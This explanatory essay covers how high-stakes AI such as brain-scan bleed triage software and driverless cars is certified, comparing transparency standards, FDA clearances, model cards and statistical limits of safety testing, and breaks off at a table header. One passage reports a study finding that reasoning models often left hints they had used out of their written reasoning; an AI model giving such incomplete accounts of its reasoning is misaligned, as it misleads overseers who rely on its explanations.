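# Safety testing and transparency conformance in the certification of high-stakes AI

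## What a safety certificate claims

Certification is a formal statement that a product or system meets stated requirements. Governments have long required some form of it for aircraft, cars and medical devices, and they now require it for artificial intelligence (AI) that does high-stakes work in the same fields, such as reading emergency scans or driving a car. A maker can support the statement mainly through transparency conformance and safety testing. Transparency conformance means meeting a standard for what the maker must disclose, record or make explainable about the system. Safety testing means running the system on chosen or sampled cases and measuring how often and how badly it fails. Many certificates rely on both.

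### Bleeding on a brain scan

Suppose a hospital is considering buying software that looks for bleeding on emergency brain scans. The patients have signs of a stroke, such as a drooping face or sudden weakness in an arm. In most of them, a clot has blocked an artery in the brain, and a clot-dissolving drug may reopen it. In the others, a blood vessel has burst, and the same drug can make the bleeding fatal.

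Symptoms alone do not show whether a stroke comes from a blocked artery or a bleed. *2026 Guideline for the Early Management of Patients With Acute Ischemic Stroke* (Prabhakaran et al., 2026) describes a Danish trial that enrolled 1,500 people with stroke symptoms before they reached hospital. Of the 902 who had a stroke, 82% had a blocked artery and 18% had a bleed. The guideline therefore advises scanning the brain to exclude bleeding before giving any treatment that reopens an artery. One hospital's protocol, in *Evaluating the Safety and Efficacy of Intravenous Thrombolysis in Acute Ischemic Stroke*, lists bleeding on the scan first among its reasons to withhold the clot-dissolving drug.

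But patients with a clot benefit more the sooner they are treated, so Prabhakaran and colleagues want hospitals to organise themselves to do the scan as fast as possible, for example within 25 minutes.

The software can do harm in two ways. It can miss a bleed, and a doctor who relies on it may then give the drug to the wrong patient. It can also delay treatment, either because staff wait for its answer or because a false alarm makes them withhold a drug the patient needed, and brain tissue dies in the meantime. Both harms are irreversible. A design that reduces one will often increase the other, since software that raises an alarm at the faintest shadow will miss few bleeds but delay many patients.

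Before the hospital switches the software on, it needs proof of how often the software misses a bleed in patients and on scanners like its own, and of how quickly the answer arrives. It also needs to know what the doctors are supposed to do with that answer. A general claim that the software is accurate doesn't cover these details.

### The parts of a certificate

Accuracy in the abstract is not enough because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions, as the US National Research Council's expert committee report *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) explains. A useful claim must therefore state the properties the system will show, the assumptions about its surroundings on which those properties depend, and the level of dependability, preferably as a number. For a safety certificate, the most important number is the acceptable failure rate, which is the highest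 rate of dangerous failure that the certifying authority will tolerate.

A certificate, then, combines a claim, the operating conditions under which it holds (the inputs, places and uses), supporting evidence, and a certifier who vouches for the whole. In November 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, cleared a real product much like the hospital's, Scaida BrainCT-ICH from the Canadian company mlHealth 360. The clearance document (FDA, 2025) has all four parts.

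| Part | The clearance of Scaida BrainCT-ICH |
|---|---|
| Claim | The software flags scans with suspected bleeding so that radiologists can put them first. It does not diagnose. |
| Operating conditions | Patients aged 22 or over; CT scans of the head without contrast dye; trained radiologists who still view the full images |
| Evidence | Checks of the software against its requirements, and a study on 294 past scans |
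| Certifier | The FDA, which found the product "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market |

The study shows how much the parts depend on one another. A panel of three neuroradiologists found bleeding in 63.9% of the scans, which came from three American institutions. The software flagged 86.7% of the scans with a bleed (its sensitivity) and left unflagged 88.7% of the scans without one (its specificity). That means it missed about 25 of the 188 patients with a bleed and raised false alarms for about 12 of the 106 without one. To pass, the lower end of the statistical margin around each figure had to exceed 80%, a threshold fixed in advance. The lower ends were 81.1% and 81.2%, so the software passed narrowly.

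A miss rate of about one bleed in eight would be far too high for software that decided who gets the drug. It is much easier to accept in software that only reorders a queue, because an unflagged scan stays in the queue and a radiologist still reads it. The 294 scans therefore support the claim that the software can reorder a queue, but fall far short of showing that it can decide who gets the drug.

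The operating conditions need the same care. Only 9.9% of the scans, or about 29, came from Siemens machines, so a hospital that owns only Siemens machines has very little evidence of how the software would perform there. Only 15% came from patients aged 40 or under. The company ran no clinical tests, which would have shown how the software works with real staff and patients. The published results also don't include how quickly the software returns an answer, so the hospital learns almost nothing about the danger of delay. mlHealth 360 is not unusual in relying on past scans. In comments to the FDA in early 2026, the Radiological Society of North America wrote that trials that follow patients forward in time remain scarce for AI devices, and that developers have trained most imaging models on past data alone.

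Evidence that a system is dependable under one set of conditions may not hold under another. The National Research Council cites the guidance software of the Ariane 4 rocket, which was dependable in that rocket but failed catastrophically when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5, where the old assumptions about its surroundings no longer held. The council adds that if a system is dependable only when its users act in a certain way, those users are part of the system, and the evidence should include how likely they are to act that way. The clearance of Scaida BrainCT-ICH assumes that radiologists view every scan in full, but a study of stored images cannot show whether tired radiologists do so at four in the morning.

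### Who stands behind it

Three kinds of certifier are in use, and their words carry different weight.

A maker can declare that its own product meets the requirements. Standards bodies call this a declaration, or first-party attestation. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) vocabulary entry *first-party attestation* rejects the term "self-certification" because readers might confuse it with the work of a certification body. An independent body can also check the product and issue a certificate. Only this counts as certification in the strict usage of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), set out in its *Conformity assessment*. Or a regulator can grant approval, as the FDA did for the brain-scan software, and without that approval the maker may not sell the product. Everyday usage calls all three "certification", which is harmless as long as the reader of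 a certificate finds out who issued it. The procedure for checking a product against legal requirements before sale is called conformity assessment, and the maker, an independent body or a regulator may carry it out, depending on the law and the product.

Safety certificates all state that someone has reviewed the matter and decided that the product has been shown to fulfil specified requirements. The IEC adds, in its definition of attestation, that such a statement is not by itself a legal guarantee. The statement is also only as good as the requirements, so even an honest certificate of conformity to a standard for user manuals is evidence only about the user manual.

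Unlike a maker's declaration, a regulator's approval involves a reviewer who has no stake in the sale and can refuse the product. But the regulator does not necessarily produce the evidence. mlHealth 360 ran the study of 294 scans, and the FDA reviewed the results. The FDA also warned in its letter that finding the product equivalent to an older one does not mean that the agency has found it to comply with other legal requirements. A buyer should ask both who issued the certificate and who produced the evidence.

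The value of the regulator's review came into dispute in 2025, when the Australian company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to relax it. Under the proposal, a maker that already held a clearance for a similar product could sell new radiology software, including software that flags urgent scans, without a fresh review. In exchange, it would commit to training, transparency and post-market monitoring, which means collecting data on failures after a system is in use and acting on them. The FDA refused in April 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the agency cited variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale. The refusal became final in September, according to a Taiwanese news report by 康 (2026), *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批*. The agency's position is easy to understand in an emergency department,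 where monitoring would find a missed bleed only after the patient had been given the drug.

### Process, documents and tests

Evidence about a system comes in three kinds. Process evidence concerns how the maker built the system, documentary evidence concerns what the maker discloses about it, and test evidence concerns how it behaves. The names can mislead because all three kinds reach the certifier as documents, including process records and test reports. Asking what an assessor would have to check helps to tell them apart.

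The hospital's scan software provides an example of each. The maker has a procedure by which specialists label the training scans and settle their disagreements, and an assessor checks it by finding out what the specialists actually did. The maker also gives the hospital a sheet listing the ages and scan types for which the software is suitable, and the assessor checks that this information is present, correct and clear. Finally, the maker has a count of the bleeds the software missed on scans it had not been given before, and the assessor checks this by looking at what the software did. Only the count is direct evidence about missed bleeds.

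The National Research Council judged the link between good process and good software too weak to serve as evidence of dependability. A factory that makes identical bolts can sample a few and infer the quality of the rest. Software makers rarely produce the same thing twice, and even the best-run organisation can produce badly flawed software.

*FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* (Carey) describes the FDA's review of several years of applications that it eventually cleared for one type of image-reading software. The agency had put every one of them on hold before clearing it, in each case partly because of faults in the performance testing or its results. Many of the makers already held an authorisation for similar software, but that experience had not reliably taught them how to test the next product.

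But process evidence may well dominate in practice. *AI Certification*, by Fresz, Brajovic and Huber, draws on two German studies of practitioners and concludes that certifiers of AI will rely mainly on analysing how developers created a system. One study consisted of 15 interviews with experts on certification and on explainability methods, techniques for showing why a model gave a particular output. The experts found these methods useful for spotting errors such as bias, but did not think they could show whether a model is safe to use. Fifteen interviews in one country cannot settle what certification will look like, but the finding gives reason to doubt that a sufficiently transparent model would need no testing.

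Testing is weaker evidence for software than for a steel beam. A beam that holds at one load will hold at slightly smaller ones, but software can handle two inputs correctly and fail on one between them. The committee therefore wanted test results alongside analysis of the design, plus enough process evidence to show, for example, that the software in the field is the software that was tested. The result is usually called a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The National Research Council called its version a dependability case and added a sensible rule of thumb that reviewing the case should cost no more than a tenth as much as building the case.

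### Why learned software resists tracing

All of this applies to any software. AI adds its own difficulty, which is clearest in aviation because that field has the strictest tradition of checking code.

Under DO-178C, the guidance for software in aircraft, a developer must be able to trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, to the tests of that code, and to their results. The tracing must also work backwards, so that no code is present without a requirement to justify it. If the scan software were built this way, a requirement might be "flag any bright region above a certain size inside the skull". A programmer would write a rule to do this, and a reviewer could point to the line that implements it.

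Learned software has no such line. Its developers write a general program with many adjustable values, called parameters, and show it a large set of scans that specialists have labelled as bleeding or not bleeding. A training procedure repeatedly adjusts the parameters until the outputs match the labels well enough, so the behaviour comes from the data. In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) explain why this prevents tracing. A model often has millions of parameters, and different inputs use different subsets of them, so nobody can follow the effect of a single one. The values do not derive from physics or from a written requirement. The intermediate steps of the calculation may also have no meaning that a person could recognise.

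So a reviewer could read every line of the scan software's code, find no faults, and still not know whether the software misses thin bleeds along the surface of the brain. If it does, the cause may be that the training scans contained too few of them, so the reviewer would have to trace the training data to link the behaviour to a requirement.

Durand and colleagues, two of whom worked at the autonomous-flight company Xwing, respond with a method that does not require inspecting the model's inner workings. The applicant lists the conditions in which the model will operate, with their expected proportions. A separate team withholds a "certification set" of examples from the developers. The applicant then estimates the probability of failure across the listed conditions and compares it with the probability that the aircraft can tolerate. On this view, explanations of how the model works internally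 may help with debugging but are not needed for certification.

This proposal is attractive, but it depends on its setting. In their example, the model only helps to find the runway and does not operate the controls, while conventional, traditionally certified software limits and monitors its output. The proposal also excludes models that keep learning in use. Even so, as they acknowledge, Europe's aviation regulator regards an estimated failure probability as necessary but not sufficient. The scan software relies on a radiologist, rather than a layer of traceable code, to catch a missed bleed.

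Fresz and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act, the 2024 law on AI systems, leaves its technical detail to harmonised standards. These are European technical standards that the EU cites in its Official Journal, and a maker that follows one is legally presumed to have met the requirements that standard covers. The worth of a European certificate will therefore depend a good deal on what these standards require.

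The hospital still has to decide whether to switch the software on. It needs to know what disclosure and testing can each prove about missed bleeds and delays, what the law requires the maker to show, and when a doctor must decide instead of the software.

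## What conformance to a transparency standard shows

People who call an AI system transparent may mean disclosure or inspectability. Disclosure means that the maker has stated facts about the system, such as who built it, which data it learned from and how often it fails. Inspectability means that a person who looks inside the system can follow how it gets from an input to an output.

A system can have either property without the other. The maker of the hospital's scan software could publish forty pages about its training scans and test results, and still nobody could follow the millions of parameters that turn a scan into an alarm. Another maker could use a hand-written rule about bright regions, like the one described earlier, that anyone could understand, but keep it secret. American courts have faced a version of this second problem with COMPAS, a score for the risk that a defendant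 will be arrested again. Its formula may be simple enough for a judge to follow, but the company that sells it treats it as a trade secret.

Publishing every parameter of a neural network does not by itself make the network's behaviour understandable. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth et al., 2021) describes the drafting of a transparency standard, and one difficulty it lists is whether a system is transparent if people can inspect all its parts but cannot understand the behaviour that emerges from them. Standards mostly require disclosure, which is much easier to check than whether people can understand the system.

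### How the standards are built

The standard Winfield and colleagues were drafting, IEEE 7001, was published in 2021 by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body that also writes the wi-fi standards. It covers all autonomous systems, from robot vacuum cleaners to medical diagnosis software. Winfield and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to write a standard on transparency.

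Their draft defines transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to someone with a stake in it. The information must be honest, bear on the causes of what the system did, and come in a form that the person can understand. A patient and an accident investigator need different information, so the standard has a separate scale, from 0 to 5, for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. For robots, two of the draft scales run roughly like this:

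| Level | Users get | Accident investigators get |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the scene before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive guide or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, commands and movements |
| 3 | A function that explains the robot's last action | A log in a standard format that also covers high-level decisions |
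| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | (not defined) | Tools for visualising the log |

An assessor awards a level by deciding only whether the required feature is demonstrably there. This made a vague ideal testable, but it also means that the levels measure what the maker provides, not how well the robot behaves. In 2021, most robots could not perform the question-answering functions at levels 3 and 4. A language model can now answer any such question fluently, so the feature is easy to supply, but it is still hard to find out whether the answer is true.

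Safety certifiers have their own transparency scale. At the lowest level, they receive documents showing how the maker checked that it had built the system correctly and that it was the right system for the job. At higher levels, they may receive the source code, whatever they need to repeat the maker's tests, and details of where the training data came from. Certifiers therefore get test evidence, but the scale doesn't set an acceptable failure rate to judge it against.

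The draft sets a very low threshold for compliance. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a robot whose only transparency measure is a user manual could qualify. Winfield and colleagues wrote that a bare statement of compliance would therefore be misleading, and that an assessment should give the level for each group along with the evidence for it.

The worked example is an imaginary robot teddy bear with cameras for eyes. A child may become addicted to the bear or believe that it cares about them. The bear reaches level 2 for users because its makers supply a manual that explains these risks to parents and an interactive online guide. An assessor can confirm that both exist, but would have to study children to learn whether the warnings help.

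A newer standard, ISO/IEC 12792, *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), catalogues the kinds of information that someone might want about an AI system, and has no levels. It groups this information under the system's social and environmental context, the system as a whole, the model inside it, and the datasets. The headings for the whole system include its intended purposes, its functional limitations, the uses that the maker rules out, and how it compares with alternatives. Inspectability is one item in the catalogue, under "access to internal elements".

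The catalogue's main value is a shared vocabulary, so that a buyer in one country and a maker in another mean the same thing by "intended purpose". ISO/IEC also expect it to help auditors and to serve as a base for stricter standards in particular industries. But the catalogue has no pass mark, so a maker who enters a poor figure under "functional correctness" has filled in the heading as fully as one who enters an excellent figure.

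Developers more often use a shorter format, the model card. Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) as a one- to two-page document that accompanies a trained model. A card states the model's intended uses and reports its test results separately for different groups and conditions, because a good average can hide poor performance for a particular group. The FDA has since published a sample card for medical devices.

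### The American list and its repeal

The United States briefly required something like a model card in hospitals. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a federal certification programme for electronic health record software. More than 96% of American hospitals use software certified under it, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*. ONC's HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024, applied to certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert.

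From January 2025, the developer had to make 31 facts about each such tool available to its users. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists many of them, including the developer, the funding source, the output, the intended use, unsuitable uses, and descriptions of the training and test data. Others covered known risks, how the developer had validated the tool, and who would maintain and monitor it. Developers had to write in plain language and put the text on the screen or on a page linked from it. They also had to disclose how well the tool performed, but the rule did not set a minimum accuracy.

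In December 2025 the same office proposed to drop the list of 31 facts. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* gives a lack of demonstrated clinical utility as one of its reasons. The government published the final rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026, and most of it takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a review by Congress's audit office. The office had proposed to remove 34 of the programme's 60 criteria, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, but in the end removed 14, as Vaidya (2026) reported in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. It still dropped the list and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools.

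Nonalgorithmic's medical AI blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) gives the fullest account of the reasons for removing the cards. The office argued that clinicians rarely opened them while treating patients, that the paperwork discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules. A large majority of commenters opposed the removal. Some replied that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and oversee software.

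The office is surely right that a doctor treating a stroke at night doesn't read about training data, but this is weak evidence that the cards were useless, because a purchasing committee has weeks to read them and can refuse to buy. The argument that the FDA covers safety is also stronger for some products than others. The scan software needs FDA clearance, and the agency will keep publishing summaries of the evidence for devices like it. Many predictive tools inside health records fall outside the FDA's device review, so a hospital that wants the 31 facts about one of them will have to require them in the purchase contract.

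### A sheet for the scan software

Suppose the maker of the scan software fills in a short sheet with headings like those in HTI-1. The entries below are invented, and the last column lists what an auditor could establish without running the software.

| Entry | What the maker writes | What an auditor can check without running it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and funding | A named company, using its own money | All of it, from company records |
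| Output | "Suspected bleed" or no flag, within two minutes | The kind of output, from the design documents, but not the two minutes |
| Intended use | Moving urgent CT scans of adults up the queue | That the manual and the advertising match it |
| Unsuitable uses | Children; scans after brain surgery; deciding on treatment | That the warning is present and clear, but not that the list is complete |
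| Training data | 40,000 scans from six hospitals, each labelled by two radiologists | The number and source of the scans, and a sample of the labels |
| Performance | Found 372 of 400 bleeds (93%) in stored scans | That a test report exists and its arithmetic is right |
| Known limits | Less reliable if the patient moved | Whether the maker's own test records support it |
| Monitoring | The maker reviews reported misses every three months | That a plan exists and, later, that the reviews took place |

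The auditor can verify the entries about the company and its paperwork almost completely, but can do much less to verify the entries on speed and missed bleeds, which matter most to the patient. If the maker hands over the stored outputs and the radiologists' labels, the auditor can recount the 372, but must still trust that the outputs came from the version on sale.

Even a correct sheet can leave out what the hospital most needs to know. Suppose 40 of the 400 bleeds were thin ones along the surface of the brain, and the software missed 20 of those and only 8 of the other 360. The figure of 93% is correct, but the software missed half of the thin bleeds. If the maker never sorted its results by type of bleed, it doesn't know this either, and it has hidden nothing. Breaking down the results as Mitchell and colleagues recommended would have revealed the problem, but only if someone had thought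 to sort them by type of bleed.

Conformance to a disclosure standard therefore proves that the maker has disclosed the required facts in the required form. Whether it also proves that the facts are correct depends on how much the assessor checks. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024), which contains the 15 interviews on explanation methods mentioned earlier, reports two certification experts' view that assessors often check very little. They said that certifiers examine whether a maker's evidence fits a standard's requirements and assume that the evidence is correct.

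### What disclosure makes possible

Disclosure is still useful because other people can act on it. A children's hospital that reads the disclosure sheet knows not to buy the software, however accurate it is in adults. The hospital doesn't need a test to decide this, but without the sheet it might make a fatal mistake.

Outsiders can also use a disclosed figure to hold the maker to account. If the maker has stated that its software finds 93% of bleeds on a described set of scans, a hospital can run the software on its own scans and compare. If the software finds only 80% of the bleeds, the hospital has grounds to complain, cancel the contract or ask what is different about its patients.

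Records matter most after something has gone wrong. If a patient dies after receiving the clot-dissolving drug, an investigator will want to know which version of the software read the scan, what it reported and when, and whether a radiologist had opened the images. A log of these details can't prevent that death but may well help prevent later ones. Winfield and colleagues based this kind of log on the flight recorder, and credited the investigations it supports with part of aviation's safety record.

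The same records let people contest a decision. A Medicare pilot in six American states uses AI to help decide in advance whether to pay for a treatment, and pays the software companies partly out of the money saved by refusals. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for records of the pilot. According to Nonalgorithmic, the records showed that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians had approved more than half of the requests that the AI did not. Without the records, a patient whose treatment was refused would not have known how often reviewers overturned the software's first answer.

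Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, also have disclosure duties, but with less outside checking than earlier proposals would have required. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new frontier model, and notify the state of critical safety incidents. It forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk but does not require an outside audit. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly independent audits and the ability to shut a model down, and would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. However, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to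 hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later, so the companies may hire auditors before the standards for the audits are settled.

### Is seeing inside a system evidence that it is safe?

So far the maker has only had to describe the scan software. Some researchers think a description is not enough for high-stakes decisions, and that people must be able to follow the system's reasoning. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act moves toward this by requiring high-risk systems to be transparent enough for their users to interpret the output.

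Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for inspectability in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She criticizes the common practice of building a model that nobody can follow and then using a second method to explain its outputs. She argues that such an explanation cannot be fully faithful, because if it matched the model in every case, it would be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user cannot tell when. Rudin would instead build models that people can follow from the start. She points out that a short set of rules using age, sex and past offences predicts re-arrest about as well as COMPAS.

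Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, took the opposite side in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium without fully understanding why it steadies mood. London thinks they were right to prescribe these drugs because experience and trials had shown that they helped. Plausible theories about mechanisms have often turned out to be false. London would choose an accurate system that nobody can explain over a less accurate but explainable one, as long as regulators limit each system to tasks on which it has been shown to be accurate.

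*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes an earlier project to predict which pneumonia patients were at low risk of dying and could be treated at home. One readable model contained a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care, where they did well. The most accurate model in the project was a neural network, but the team declined to use it because it had presumably learned the same pattern and they had no way to see what else it had learned.

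Testing on held-out past patients could not have exposed this error, since those patients had received the same intensive care. Reading the rule exposed it at once, which is good evidence for Rudin's view that inspection can catch faults that tests miss. London can fairly reply that nobody had tested the model for its intended job. It predicted who died under existing care, but the question was who could safely go home. A trial that followed new patients would have answered that. But certifiers of medical AI often have only past data, and past data hid the asthma problem.

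Rudin's advice is hard to follow for the scan software, though. Her strongest examples use a few meaningful facts about a person, while a brain scan consists of millions of brightness values, none of which means anything alone. She does describe image models that explain an output by showing similar patches from their training images. If one of these found bleeds as reliably as the best network, the hospital should prefer it. If it missed more bleeds, patients would die for the sake of readability, and London's argument seems to me stronger.

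Most makers of imaging software would have to rely on the explanation methods that Rudin distrusts. The experts whom Fresz, Göbels and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 disagreed about what these methods should contribute to a certificate. Some expected them to matter little because certification would rest on performance thresholds. Others, especially those who had used the methods successfully, wanted to accept them as one small piece of evidence alongside testing. Nearly all agreed that nobody can truly measure explainability, or at least not without studying users. The researchers recruited the experts from their own networks, which may have affected how opinions divided.

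Several of the experts' reasons are more than matters of preference. Different methods can give different explanations of the same output, with no way to tell which is right. Some methods give different results when repeated. Even an honest maker can submit a false explanation without knowing it, and a dishonest one can produce almost any explanation it likes. One expert with a background in neuroscience added that people are no better, because they also make quick judgements and afterwards give reasons that were not their real motives. A radiologist who recognises a bleed at a glance may be doing this.

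Researchers have since tested whether explanations are faithful, meaning that they reflect what the model actually did. In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2021), Arun and colleagues tested eight methods of making saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that supposedly drove the model's output. One test was to scramble the parameters of a model that reads chest X-rays, which should completely change a faithful map. Every method failed at least one test.

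Written explanations have a similar problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to the answers in test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models may do better, but an assessor would have to test them to find out. A model's explanations can therefore support a certificate only if tests have shown that they are reliable.

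A coloured map could still be useful in the hospital. When the software raises an alarm, the map shows the radiologist which region to check for blood, which would help to clear up false alarms quickly. But when the software misses a bleed, it raises no alarm and gives the radiologist no region to check.

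## What a safety test can and cannot show

A safety test of the scan software counts the bleeds it misses in past patients. The hospital cares about how many it will miss in future patients. Statisticians have a simple way to estimate that from the test result, but it works only if the future patients resemble the past ones.

### What a clean run proves

If the software reads 300 scans with a bleed and misses none, its true miss rate may still be above zero, because the result could be luck. Software that misses 5% of bleeds would miss none of the 300 about once in five million attempts, so a rate that high can be dismissed. Software that misses 1% would do so about once in twenty attempts, and software that misses 0.5% more than once in five.

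The general rule uses p for the true miss rate. The software catches any one bleed with probability 1 − p, and n bleeds in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out every value of p that would have given a run with no misses less than a 5% chance. The largest p that remains satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the largest remaining p is about 3/n.

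If a system has no failures in n trials, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A system that detects all 300 bleeds in a test therefore has a miss rate below 1% at that confidence, and showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 bleeds without a miss. The rule assumes that the trials are independent, so the result on one scan does not affect the next, and representative, so the test has the same mix of patients and scanners as the hospital.

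The 95% figure assumes a single attempt. Software that misses exactly 1% of bleeds will pass the 300-bleed test one time in twenty. A maker that tries twenty such versions on fresh scans should expect one to pass, and if it reports only that one, the certificate will look as good as one earned honestly. The certifier therefore needs to know how many attempts the maker made.

The test must include more bleeds if the software misses any. To show a miss rate below 1%, the maker needs about 470 bleeds if the software misses one and about 630 if it misses two.

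Bleeds are also scarce. In the Danish trial described earlier, only about 160 of the 1,500 people had one. At that rate, collecting 3,000 bleeds would require about 28,000 suspected strokes. No single hospital will do this before buying a product, which helps explain why makers prefer archives of old scans.

The rule also applies separately to each kind of case. If 30 of the 300 bleeds are thin, a test with no misses shows only that the software misses fewer than about 10% of thin bleeds. To claim a miss rate below about 1% for thin bleeds, a maker needs to test 300 of them without a miss. Testers also need separate counts of false alarms, measured on scans without a bleed, and of answers that arrive too late to be useful.

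### One in a billion

A large company could collect a few thousand scans, though it would be hard. Testing cannot feasibly demonstrate the much lower failure rates that some industries aim for, such as one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours in aviation.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long such a test would take. If a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a single copy would run for more than a million years on average before it failed. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear, and Butler and Finelli thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies. One failure is also a poor basis for an estimate. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is this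 low, the 10,000 copies would have to run for about 340 years without a failure.

Engineers can also repair the program whenever it fails and project the improvement forward, but reaching the target this way can take far too long. Butler and Finelli made such a projection using data from an earlier experiment. In one program, removing six bugs had cut the chance of failure from 98% per input to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures are found early, so the remaining ones take much longer to find.

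They found an exception for slow systems. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so testers can't run through its working life much faster than real time. If a system receives only one input a day and testers can feed it ten a second, they could reach the same target in about 16 months. The scan software seems to qualify, since a hospital may see only a few suspected strokes a day and a computer can process thousands of stored scans overnight. But somebody has to establish the right answer for every scan, and no archive contains a billion different brain bleeds, so testers would run out of well-labelled bleeds long before they ran out of computer time.

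Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much a clean test should change a reasonable person's mind. Their method is Bayesian, which means that it starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it in the light of the evidence. Suppose an observer begins with no idea of the rate and treats every value as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of running for a further t hours without one is

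t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If we know only that a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, one chance in ten of running another 9,000, and about one in a thousand of running another million. Similarly, a hospital that knows only that the software caught 300 bleeds in a row should put the odds of at least one miss among the next 300 bleeds at roughly even.

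This is consistent with the 3/n rule, though it may sound much more pessimistic, because the same calculation leaves a 5% chance that the failure rate is above 3/t₀. A result of "below 1% with 95% confidence" still allows for many failures if the system is used on many patients.

Littlewood and Strigini admitted that total ignorance is an unrealistic starting point, since engineers usually know something about a program before they test it. They therefore calculated how confident an observer must be before a test in order to accept the system after it. In one example, the requirement is an even chance of running for a million hours, and the test covers a thousand. The observer can accept the system after the test only if they already believed it had a 46% chance of lasting a million hours. The test raises that figure to 50%, so almost all of the confidence comes from the observer's prior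 belief.

The maker's record can give only limited support to such a strong belief. Again assuming no prior knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini calculated that a method that has succeeded n times out of n will succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten products, the eleventh still has a one in twelve chance of falling short. Even this estimate is generous, because it assumes that the products are alike, and nobody has a good measure of how alike two programs are.

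More practically, they suggested designing the surrounding system so that the software does not need to be so reliable. They cited British nuclear guidelines under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however well it was built. Any reliability beyond that had to come from separate safety devices.

At the hospital, the separate device is the radiologist. If the software and the radiologist each miss one bleed in 100, the pair will miss only one in 10,000 provided that their misses are independent. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder. A tired radiologist may well miss the same thin bleed that the software misses, so the hospital would have to measure how often both miss the same bleed.

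### What 271 million miles can show

Driverless cars are the best example of this arithmetic, because researchers calculated the required distances a decade ago and one company has since driven them. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock started from the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are at least as safe as human drivers, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which again follows from the 3/n rule. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years.

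That is the best case, because cars that match human drivers will be in some fatal crashes. To measure their death rate to within 20%, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Safer cars would take even longer to measure. Kalra and Paddock concluded that nobody could establish the death rate by test-driving before release. Injuries are more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles for human drivers, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough for a comparison.

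At the time, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. The project became Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's best case. Waymo compares its crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages and differences.

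| Outcome | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
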